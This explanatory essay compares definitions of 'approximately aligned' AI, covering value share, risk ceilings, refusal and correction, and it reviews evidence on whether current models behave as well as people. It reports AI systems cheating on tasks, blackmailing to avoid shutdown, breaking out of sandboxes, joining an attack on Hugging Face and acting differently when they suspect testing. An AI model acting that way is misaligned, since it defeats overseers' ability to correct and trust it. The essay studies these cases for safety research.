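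Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people, even with total power, would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both in leaving others alive and in making the future pleasant to live in. That seems plausible, but it is a low standard, because someone could meet it and still lose most of the value the future might have contained.

### How much kindness survival requires

Value fragility has clear exceptions. In a 2025 appendix, Carlsmith mentions "nice" values, which include some concern for how things go by other people's standards. An agent with such values can leave you free to listen to the music you like even if it doesn't share your taste.

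In online exchanges with Soares in 2023, Christiano argued that very little kindness might be enough for humanity to survive an AI takeover. Most people care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. AIs that learn from human behaviour might acquire a trace of the same concern, even if their other goals went badly wrong. That could be enough, because sparing humanity would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If an AI valued all resources equally and had the whole Sun to use, it would spare the Earth as long as it cared about humanity more than about that fraction of its resources. If it could also reach other stars, far less kindness would be enough.

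In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of one. Even a slightly kind AI might kill people in a struggle for control, or because they could interfere with its plans or build a rival.

Soares replied that human kindness is an accident of how our ancestors evolved, in small groups where caring about relatives and allies was an advantage. AI training works differently, so he saw no reason to expect it to produce even a trace of the same feeling. He also argued that an AI could have many motives close to kindness, most of which would not lead it to let people live as they choose. An AI might have a slight wish for contented creatures, for example, and satisfy it by creating simple beings that are easier to please than humans.

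Christiano thinks an AI might give humanity's wishes a tiny weight, while Soares expects the weight to be zero or to fall on something else. Sparing people would require little sacrifice from an AI, but this helps only if Christiano is right, because an AI that gives their wishes no weight won't sacrifice anything for them. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the worry that niceness is a narrow target, and that an AI optimising hard for niceness might need to have exactly the right version of it. He still thinks it is an open question whether human niceness developed predictably enough, rather than by accident, to offer some comfort.

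The dispute matters less for an AI that is as aligned as a typical human, since it would have much more than a trace of kindness and would care about people themselves. Soares's objections would then be reasons to doubt that developers could build such an AI, not to expect it to kill everyone. But even an AI kind enough to guarantee human survival might not bring about a good future. It could leave people the Earth and its sunlight and use everything else for purposes they consider worthless. People might then live well for hundreds of millions of years but lose almost everything humanity could have had.

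## Five ways to define "approximately aligned"

Someone who cares only about human survival could call an AI that left people nothing but the Earth approximately aligned, while someone who cares about everything humanity might have achieved could call it a disaster. The phrase "approximately aligned" could mean at least five things:

- *Goal closeness*: the AI ranks possible outcomes in nearly the same order as people do.
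- *Value share*: if the AI shaped the future, the result would contain most of the value of the best achievable future.
- *Risk ceiling*: the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe is below a stated limit.
- *Refusal*: the AI turns down every chance to go rogue that it actually gets.
- *Correction*: the AI lets its operators shut it down, retrain it or change its instructions, so that they can repair their mistakes.

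### Goal closeness

You could measure how close an AI's goals are to a person's by taking many pairs of possible outcomes and counting how often the two prefer the same one. Grace's distance *d*, between the values an AI has and the values its developers intended, is a less formal version of this measure.

The score depends on which outcomes you include. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a company that trains a fleet of self-driving cars by rewarding them for avoiding accidents, keeping up with the speed limit and moving smoothly. One day all the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with nobody inside to interfere. The cars and their designers would have ranked almost every outcome the same way for journeys with a passenger,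 but they disagreed about empty journeys, which the designers had not thought of.

The score also depends on whose goals you compare with the AI's. Minai (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that there is no single set of human values for an AI to match, and that an AI aligned with everyone is no more realistic than a person aligned with everyone. You could compare the AI with its operator, with an average of many people or with whichever person it most resembles, and get three different scores.

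Even a perfect score would not mean that people stay in control. Carlsmith points out that an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would still have a reason to take over, because people might make worse use of the world than it would. Goal closeness doesn't measure what an AI is willing to do to achieve its goals.

### Value share

An AI's value share is (*A* − *Z*)/(*B* − *Z*), where *A* is the value, by human standards, of the future the AI would bring about, *B* is the value of the best achievable future, and *Z* is the value of an empty world. An AI could have strange goals and still score well if pursuing them happened to produce a good world. If value is fragile, an AI with almost the right goals could score close to zero.

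This definition can favour reckless gambles. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 1,000, today's world continuing indefinitely is worth 10, and an empty world is worth nothing. An AI that reliably kept the world as it is would score 1 per cent. An AI with an even chance of producing either the best future or human extinction would have an expected score of 50 per cent. A developer who looked only at value share would choose the second AI.

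Value share also doesn't account for who makes the decisions. Carlsmith doubts that handing the world to a perfectly benevolent AI dictator would clearly be an ideal end to work on alignment. He considers the reply that such a dictator would, by definition, deal with anything that made its rule less than ideal, but he is still very reluctant to install one. Someone who shares his reluctance could count human control as part of a future's value, and so include it in *A* and *B*, but then the score would depend heavily on how much weight they gave it.

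### Risk ceiling

A ceiling on risk has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, the period or number of tasks it covers, and the highest acceptable probability. For example, in 2022 Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Taken literally, the definition would include an AI with a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone and one that was certain to kill 900 million people. Yudkowsky was not recommending either. He thinks almost all the difficulty is in reducing the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that anyone who managed this could probably get it below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. The requirement that the AI carry out a pivotal act is just as important as the percentage. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe but does nothing to stop another company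 from destroying the world six months later.

Soares uses the same threshold and compares it to finding a circuit that gives the right answer slightly more than half the time. Engineers can make such a circuit reliable by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If it is right 51 per cent of the time, about 13,500 independent runs make the majority right 99 per cent of the time. The comparison illustrates why he expects further progress to be easy, but it is weak evidence for that expectation. Repeated runs help only if the errors are independent, and a failed pivotal act might leave nobody to try again.

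In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. They call a prepotent AI misaligned if it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They chose extinction as the threshold because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, but they say a different threshold might suit other purposes.

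This criterion doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent, or even to have goals. Critch and Krueger describe a system that copies itself too fast for anyone to intervene, and compare it to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host. They also expect human survival to take deliberate effort, because people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. An arbitrary prepotent AI would therefore probably leave the Earth as uninhabitable as an arbitrary planet. Critch and Krueger don't estimate how much care would be enough to prevent this.

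An AI that kept humanity alive in permanent captivity would pass their test, although people would have lost their future. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer about what an AI would do, so anyone who wants to set a limit on risk has to add a probability.

Carlsmith's 2021 report calls an AI practically aligned if it does not misbehave on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. He also defines a narrower version that counts only attempts to gain or keep power. The AI that cuts off one town's electricity during storms fails the broader test but can pass the narrower one. A risk ceiling based on the narrower version would limit the chance that an AI ever tries to gain or keep power in the situations it meets, whether or not it succeeds.

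It also matters whether accidents count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that if alignment means never contributing to any catastrophe, all technology is misaligned. Cars, for example, contribute to climate change, though the people who built the first ones didn't intend that. The paper proposes counting a catastrophe against an AI only if the AI changes the world in the course of maximising its reward, as the self-driving cars do when they get rid of their passengers. This is a sensible test of whether a system has a bad objective, but an estimate of the total existential risk from AI would still have to include accidents, which can be just as deadly.

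### Why the unit matters

A 5 per cent risk could mean 5 per cent per task, per year or over an AI's whole period of use. If an AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each time it takes a major action, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten actions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. After fourteen actions, a catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk over ten actions below 5 per cent, the risk per action would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

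The total would be lower if the acts were not independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is treacherous, and that a treacherous AI would strike at its first opportunity. Ten acts would then be no riskier than one, and surviving the first would be strong evidence that the AI is not treacherous. If a treacherous AI would instead wait for its best opportunity, surviving the first nine acts might reveal almost nothing about the tenth.

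The same safety record can look very different in different units. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), modern commercial airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. In a year with 40 million flights, that rate would produce two or three fatal accidents. It took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about a hundred. Engineers could learn from every crash during that time, which would be impossible after an accident that killed all of humanity.

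Minai's standard of "bounded alignment" has no such unit. It requires an AI's behaviour to be almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and Minai says we should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. But an AI that makes a million decisions a day, 99.99 per cent of them acceptable, still makes 100 unacceptable ones. All of them might be rude emails, or one might be the release of a virus. Minai's standard limits how often an AI misbehaves but not how badly, so it describes good everyday conduct much better than existential safety.

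### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to make a powerful AI safe. A sovereign AI would want exactly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and people would trust it to shape the whole future even though it would accept no correction. A corrigible AI would not want exactly what people want, but would somehow still not kill them or take over. He believes neither approach is workable at present. The values of a sovereign AI are too complicated to get right on the first attempt, he says, and corrigibility goes against the incentives of almost any capable planner. He also believes people make the problem seem easier than it is by switching between the two approaches.

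In 2025, Carlsmith argued that developers should not try to build a sovereign AI, and that they can tolerate much larger errors if they don't. He accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile under extreme optimisation, and he also accepts that current training methods may well produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives. But he wants AIs that follow instructions without going rogue, and he thinks an AI with strange drives might still do that.

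Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, while someone with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if refusing would lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat following instructions as that kind of rule. It should check whether an action follows its instructions now, without trying to maximise how many instructions it follows over its lifetime. An AI that tried to maximise the total might resist being switched off, since it can't follow instructions after that.

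A rule about actions works like a filter, and Carlsmith thinks a filter can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. A program can classify new photographs of cats well even if it recognises cats differently from people. Producing the most cat-like image possible would probably require a concept of a cat much closer to ours, because searching for that image would exploit any flaw in the concept. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases, and still be honest in every dangerous situation it meets. Even if it weren't, a mistake about honesty would not automatically give it a reason to seize power, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal would.

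Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct would make an obedient AI rebel. The lack of one is only modest evidence that they wouldn't, since few people have looked. He also expects strange motives to make an AI harder to predict. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on an AI smarter than people to restrain itself because of motives nobody understands. He wants developers to use AIs of intermediate ability to find a better method before they build a superintelligence.

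### Refusal and the four factors

An AI meets the refusal standard if it never chooses to go rogue in the situations it actually encounters. Going rogue means acting against its operators to gain or keep power, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world. The standard doesn't cover how the AI would behave in situations that never arise.

Carlsmith identifies four factors that determine whether an AI would prefer to go rogue. *Satisfaction* is how much it likes its best alternative to going rogue. *Ambition* is how much it wants the power it would gain. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power. *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing. The AI's chance of success determines how much each of the last three matters.

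His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has about a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction is how much she likes her current job and life. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million to spend as a fugitive. Her inhibition includes her dislike of lying and stealing, and her failure aversion includes her fear of prison.

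A simple formula for this uses *S* for satisfaction, *A* for ambition, *I* for inhibition, *F* for failure aversion and *p* for the chance of success. Stealing is worth *p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* to her, and she steals if this is more than *S*. Suppose *S* is 2, *A* is 10 and *F* is 8.

| Employee's situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of stealing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
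| Might well get caught | 50% | 3 | −0.5 | Keeps her job |
| Almost certain to get away with it | 99% | 3 | 6.9 | Steals |
| Almost certain to get away with it, with a stronger conscience | 99% | 9 | 0.9 | Keeps her job |
| Same strong conscience, but finds a method she hardly objects to | 99% | 1 | 8.8 | Steals |

The woman has the same conscience in the first two rows, and only her chance of success differs. In the third row, a stronger conscience keeps her honest, but in the last row she finds a way around it.

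Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to explain why many people expect a superintelligence to take over. If it could do so easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a method it did not mind using. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough for it to go rogue. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence could be in this position. But he thinks developers may well be able to avoid creating such an AI, and that less capable AIs would have fewer and riskier options for taking over.

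Carlsmith also criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for concluding too quickly that an AI with some ambition would attempt a takeover. They argue that an AI with many strange drives will probably have at least one that can't be fully satisfied, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that the AI's inhibition and aversion to failure could still outweigh that drive. Developers can therefore work on both the AI's motives and its options, much as societies prevent crime by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors.

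### Permitted routes to forbidden ends

The main objection to relying on refusal is that a capable AI might obey every rule and still take over. If developers teach it never to lie, it can look for a plan without lies, and if they then forbid it to copy itself to other computers, it can look for a plan that does neither. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem.

The danger grows with the number of workable rogue plans an AI can think of. Suppose each plan has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the AI's rules. If the AI can think of 10 such plans, the chance that at least one gets past is about 10 per cent. If it can think of 1,000, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent.

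An AI with a weak aversion to lying may still lie when it has enough to gain, but one with an absolute prohibition might become so cautious about breaking it that it was no longer useful. Carlsmith therefore prefers strong but finite inhibitions, though he admits that finding the right strength could be hard. An AI's understanding of the world might also change so much that a concept such as "lying" no longer applied in the way its developers expected.

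Developers can't avoid the problem by building only AIs without long-term goals. They could use such AIs for some work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour. But customers will also want an AI that can make money for them over ten years, and it will do that more easily if it is willing to break the law. The AI must want to follow the instruction to stay within the law as well as the instruction to make money.

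Carlsmith notes that this objection applies just as much to an AI that fully lives up to human ideals of virtue. It therefore also applies to an AI with an ordinary conscience. He replies that developers can limit the number of rogue plans available, tell the AI about the most important forms of rogue behaviour, ask it to avoid whatever these have in common, and use other obedient AIs to help look for loopholes. He adds that current models have followed instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training. However, OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

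The comparison with classifying photographs of cats is weakest here. Unlike a photograph, a planner with a difficult goal searches for whatever its rules allow, so it tends to find the mistakes in them. Carlsmith's case for tolerating errors is therefore strong for an AI that rarely gets a chance to go rogue, but much weaker for one that can choose among thousands of workable plans.

### Correction

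An AI meets the correction standard if it doesn't resist, deceive or work around its operators when they try to stop it, retrain it or give it new instructions. It must also remain useful, and not try to get itself switched off. If a flaw does *h* units of harm a month and the operators take *t* months to find and fix it, the total harm is *ht*, but if the AI resists correction, the harm can continue indefinitely.

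Correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the first mistake doesn't kill everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy and discovers that less intelligent people tend to be happier. It gradually encourages its users to live carefree, thoughtless lives, and people might not notice for a generation, if ever. This could happen even if the chatbot would have accepted correction at once.

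People sometimes use "corrigible" for any powerful AI that is safe despite having imperfect values, and sometimes only for one that accepts correction. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with humans. Most would resist being killed or brainwashed, so they are not corrigible in the stricter sense. But they are not trying to wipe out humanity, so they are corrigible in the looser sense, at least with the power they have now.

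Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility is unnatural for a mind that plans towards outcomes, because it can't achieve a goal, even fetching coffee, if it has been shut down. MIRI tried and failed to describe a coherent agent that would let people shut it down without wanting to be shut down. Yudkowsky compares training a capable AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might repeat that answer in training, but it would probably go wrong on new problems.

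Carlsmith thinks this research focused too much on agents that pursue one fixed goal over time. An AI that checked whether each action followed its instructions would have no such goal, so it might accept shutdown without contradiction. He takes more seriously the vaguer worry that intelligent, self-aware minds strongly tend to want to pursue their own ends.

Minai considers this tendency unavoidable. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need autonomy, creativity, motivation of its own and the ability to keep learning, and he thinks these qualities would also let it disobey. Over a long life, it might also lose whatever good behaviour its makers had given it. But Minai defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, which already includes much of the independence he warns about. An AI might do all the work of a good waiter without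 any purposes of its own.

The strawberry problem tests both ability and restraint. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes Soares's 2022 description of it. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells would require great ability, making strawberries and not something else would show that people could direct the AI, and stopping afterwards would suggest that it was corrigible. The test is far from complete, because an AI could stop only to wait for a better opportunity.

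### Three test cases

Three imaginary AIs show how much the definitions differ. The sovereign AI has nearly the right values, takes control of the world and accepts no correction. The obedient AI reliably follows instructions and accepts shutdown, but if it pursued its strange drives without limit, the world would become worthless. The human-like AI has an ordinary person's values and would never massacre anyone, but it resists shutdown as a person would resist death.

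| Definition | Sovereign AI with nearly right values | Obedient AI with alien motives | Human-like AI that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal closeness | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Value share | Fails if value is fragile, but may pass otherwise | Depends on how people use it | Depends on people while they are in charge, and on value fragility if it takes over |
| Risk ceiling | May pass if only extinction counts, but fails if permanent loss of control counts | Passes if its obedience is reliable enough | May pass with ordinary power, but nobody knows with great power |
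| Refusal | Fails, because it takes control | Passes | Fails, because resisting shutdown is rogue behaviour |
| Correction | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The obedient AI does best on the last three definitions, although its goals are the least like ours. Goal closeness is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI is safe to use, but researchers could use it to compare methods of teaching values. Value share is useful for deciding whether to trust an AI with the whole future, because the AI's values would then determine what that future was like.

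A government deciding whether to let a company run a powerful AI needs a risk ceiling for specified catastrophes over a set number of tasks or years. Refusal is a more practical target for developers who use AIs under supervision, because they can partly control which situations arise and test the AI in similar ones. Correction matters most for an AI that people will use for a long time, since they are likely to find flaws they missed at first. Whether AIs could also correct flaws in their successors is a separate problem.

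A typical person would meet the definition based on closeness of goals but not the one based on correction, so whether human-level alignment is enough depends partly on which definition is used. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he would be more or less content for somebody to give the keys to the universe to Christiano or another researcher, Carl Shulman. He trusted the character of both, but still expected them to return the keys later.

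## How current AI systems compare with people

Very few researchers have given people and AI systems the same honesty test, so nobody can say with confidence whether today's systems are as aligned as a typical human. Researchers know much more about how often AI systems break rules, but most of their studies didn't include people for comparison.

### People and models with the same instructions

The closest comparison comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues. In the paper's first task, participants reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by lying. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. Some asked for honest reports, some for a little cheating and some for as much cheating as possible. The researchers gave these instructions to the language model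 GPT-4 and to 975 other people, whom they paid to comply. They later tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

In the die task, people and models nearly always complied with instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent, while about half of the people refused. A second task, with 869 human agents, involved declaring income subject to a 35 per cent tax for the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and models roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The gap in the die task remained when the researchers gave models instructions written for people, and people instructions written for models.

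A model that cheats on request is doing what its operator wants, so these models did better than people on intent alignment but worse by the standard of an ordinary conscience. If AIs like these replaced a dictator's officials, the dictator would meet much less resistance. The models became more honest when the researchers added a warning. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

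The human standard for honesty also varied greatly with how people reported. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15 per cent were when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by giving it a general goal. An AI that was honest half the time would be much less honest than the people who reported for themselves, but more honest than those who delegated.

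Other studies compare models with human results from earlier research. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used cooperation games, in which players decide how much of their money to contribute to the group. People typically start generously and give less as the game goes on. Ten of eleven language models did not reproduce this decline, although a simple program that contributes only as long as others do went from giving 48 per cent of its money to 7 per cent.

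Letting players punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. The models behaved like people at the start of a game but diverged later, so a short test of one model may reveal little about how a large group of AIs would behave over months. These results weaken any argument that well-behaved AIs would keep one another in check as people do.

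### What a fair comparison would need

Asking models moral questions is easier than observing their behaviour, but the answers are hard to interpret. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Among the students in an earlier study, 27 per cent would push a man into its path, 34 per cent would flip a switch and 39 per cent would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. Their answer is within the human range, but it doesn't show what either model would do if it controlled the switch.

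Even a model's stated answer may not be stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements did not hold up. A fair comparison would therefore test models and people on the same many wordings.

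The test should also be new to the models. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room gives it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a similar test on three language models. None of them followed the majority when the researchers did not name the experiment, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform when they did. The two Llama models did not change. A researcher who used only the named version would have concluded that gpt-oss-120B conforms as readily as people do, when it was probably reproducing a result from its training data.

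Stakes are harder to match between people and models. A person who refuses to cheat in an experiment gives up money they could have spent, while a model gives up nothing comparable. Sample sizes are also hard to compare, because running one model a thousand times is closer to testing one person than to testing a thousand people.

No laboratory study is large enough to measure the rare, extreme behaviour that matters most for existential risk. If researchers watched 975 people and none of them did anything monstrous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 24 million people worldwide. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a single case.

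### Rule-breaking without a human group

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on their own. Each task made clear that the user expected honest work, but left an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and a clue in the image data led to a file containing the answer. The agent was counted as cheating only if it opened the file, not if it just noticed the clue.

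Cheating rates, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Even Opus 5.5 cheated on 62 per cent of the mathematics tasks, although it never cheated on five of the other kinds. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. One agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

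Rates like these depend heavily on the model and on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed 12 models in simulated workplaces. On average they broke 4.7 per cent of the rules that a user stated directly and 32 per cent of the rules that appeared only in documents. Six models broke between 50 and 66 per cent of the document rules, and the other six broke about 6 per cent or fewer. A setting that made the agents more persistent raised the averages to 8.5 per cent for stated rules and 44 per cent for document rules. People presumably also pay more attention to their manager than to the staff handbook, but nobody gave office workers the same tasks for comparison.

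Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested only AIs in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, but they describe a human version of the experiment. Students find that the answer key for their homework is wrong, but the teacher will accept only answers that match it. One student announces that he copied the key and that everyone does it. The researchers wanted to know whether the others would follow him.

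Their AI agents had to write short programs that passed five automatic checks, one of which contradicted the instructions. One task was to identify leap years, but a check wrongly counted 1900 as one. The researchers divided 1,260 agents, built from seven models, into teams of three and added a scripted teammate to each. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9 per cent when the teammate said nothing, 66.2 per cent when it admitted to cheating, and 55.7 per cent when it reported the problem honestly. Good and bad examples therefore both had an effect, but only on models that cheated some of the time. In earlier work with the same seven models, two had never cheated and one had cheated every time.

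The agents also copied their teammate's excuses. Among those that cheated, 13.7 per cent called it normal when their teammate had called it normal, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate was silent. Agents told that a human auditor would read the team chat discussed their tasks, which the rules forbade, twice as often as agents that were not told. Telling students that the principal reviews recordings of the room would probably not make them break the rules more often.

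The most alarming tests also lack a human comparison group. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described simulations in which models from several companies blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. It later reported four more kinds of failure in simulations, in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions and coached people to disclose confidential information. Critics of the blackmail test replied that its designers had made blackmail as attractive as possible, and that many sane people would have resorted to it too. They may be right, but nobody has tested people in the same situation.

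### The incidents of 2026

Some failures in 2026 affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face. METR's August report found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored, and METR found no sign that they were mainly after the answers. That motive fits the theory of instrumental convergence.

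Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58 per cent) joined an attack. They exchanged messages and did not decide independently, so the percentage can't be taken as any one agent's chance of joining. It is evidence of how quickly misconduct can spread among similar AIs, and much weaker evidence of what one of them would do alone.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in 2026, or about 8 per cent. This figure does not show the rate of misconduct at work, which also depends on how often models encounter opportunities like those in the tests. Similarly, an employer who left cash in front of 122 employees and saw 10 take it would learn something about how employees respond to temptation, but not how many thefts to expect on a normal day.

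Suppose that one ordinary task in a thousand gives an AI a comparable opportunity to misbehave, and that it takes 10 out of every 122 such opportunities. It would then misbehave in about 82 of every million tasks, or one in 12,000. If one task in ten gave it the opportunity, the rate would be a hundred times higher. Nobody knows how often ordinary tasks do so. Because the sample is small, 10 out of 122 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent, even if the runs were independent. Tests could also understate the rate in real work if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

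In September, Reuters carried a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that testing can catch a problem before release, but also that a leading developer could not, at that point, make its newest model reliably stay within its limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists milder cases. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

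Anthropic's newer models seem to misbehave less in one kind of test. The test used more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

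| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The improvement could come partly from better character and partly from better recognition of tests, and the percentages don't separate the two.

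Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made the company less certain. The rating was still "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and again in November for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the latest rating but complains that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes".

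A low rating does not mean that a model is as trustworthy as a person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the basis for the September ratings, argues partly that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. An untrustworthy person can also be low-risk if they are weak and closely watched. Anthropic says it could be wrong, for example if dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow, or if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

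### Which human standard current models meet

Some current models may already behave as well as typical people do under ordinary supervision. The two models that never cheated on impossible programming tasks probably did better than a class of students with a faulty answer key would have.

No current model has shown that it meets the standard of a carefully chosen professional. A bank would not keep a clerk who wrote that he should not open a colleague's file and then opened it. Employers keep people who sometimes cut corners, but few would keep someone who broke into another company to find out how his performance review worked.

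The evidence is weakest for the remaining two standards. Good behaviour under supervision does not show that a model has a typical person's values, and no test is large enough to show that a model is no more likely than a random person to do something catastrophic. The Hugging Face attack is a bad sign, since it is hard to imagine 700 of 1,200 ordinary office workers joining a break-in during a skills test. But crowds of ordinary people have joined riots and looting, and nobody has tested how 1,200 people would respond to the agents' instructions.

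### Whether good behaviour will last

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, thinks existing alignment methods will probably be enough. Transformer reports that he left his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He argues that language models learn what people consider good and bad from human writing, and that further training then pushes them towards the good fairly easily. Models mostly reason honestly in writing, and nobody has caught one planning to take over the world. He thinks current models are not clever enough to hide such plans. He also expects developers to get many attempts, because no new model will be far enough ahead of the others for a single failure to be fatal.

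He made this case before the attack on Hugging Face. One of his claims was that each new release cheats less than the last. The sandbox results for Claude support this claim, but Phan and colleagues found that older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on the same tasks. His point about repeated attempts has been better supported. The incidents did real harm, but the developers survived them, investigated and changed their methods.

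Other researchers have become more hopeful but do not agree that the problem is nearly solved. Until January 2026, Dalrymple put the chance that AI causes human extinction at between 40 and 50 per cent. Dalrymple's estimate is now lower, but its range still starts at 5 per cent.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, says the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods will work for this. His colleague Jan Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. This view is compatible with nearly everything Garriga-Alonso has observed. Human supervisors can still check most of what today's models do, so the models' good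 behaviour is mainly evidence about systems that people can check.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects trouble once AI becomes more powerful than people, because it would then have many more options, including ways of hiding what it does. More tests of weaker systems can't fully resolve this concern.

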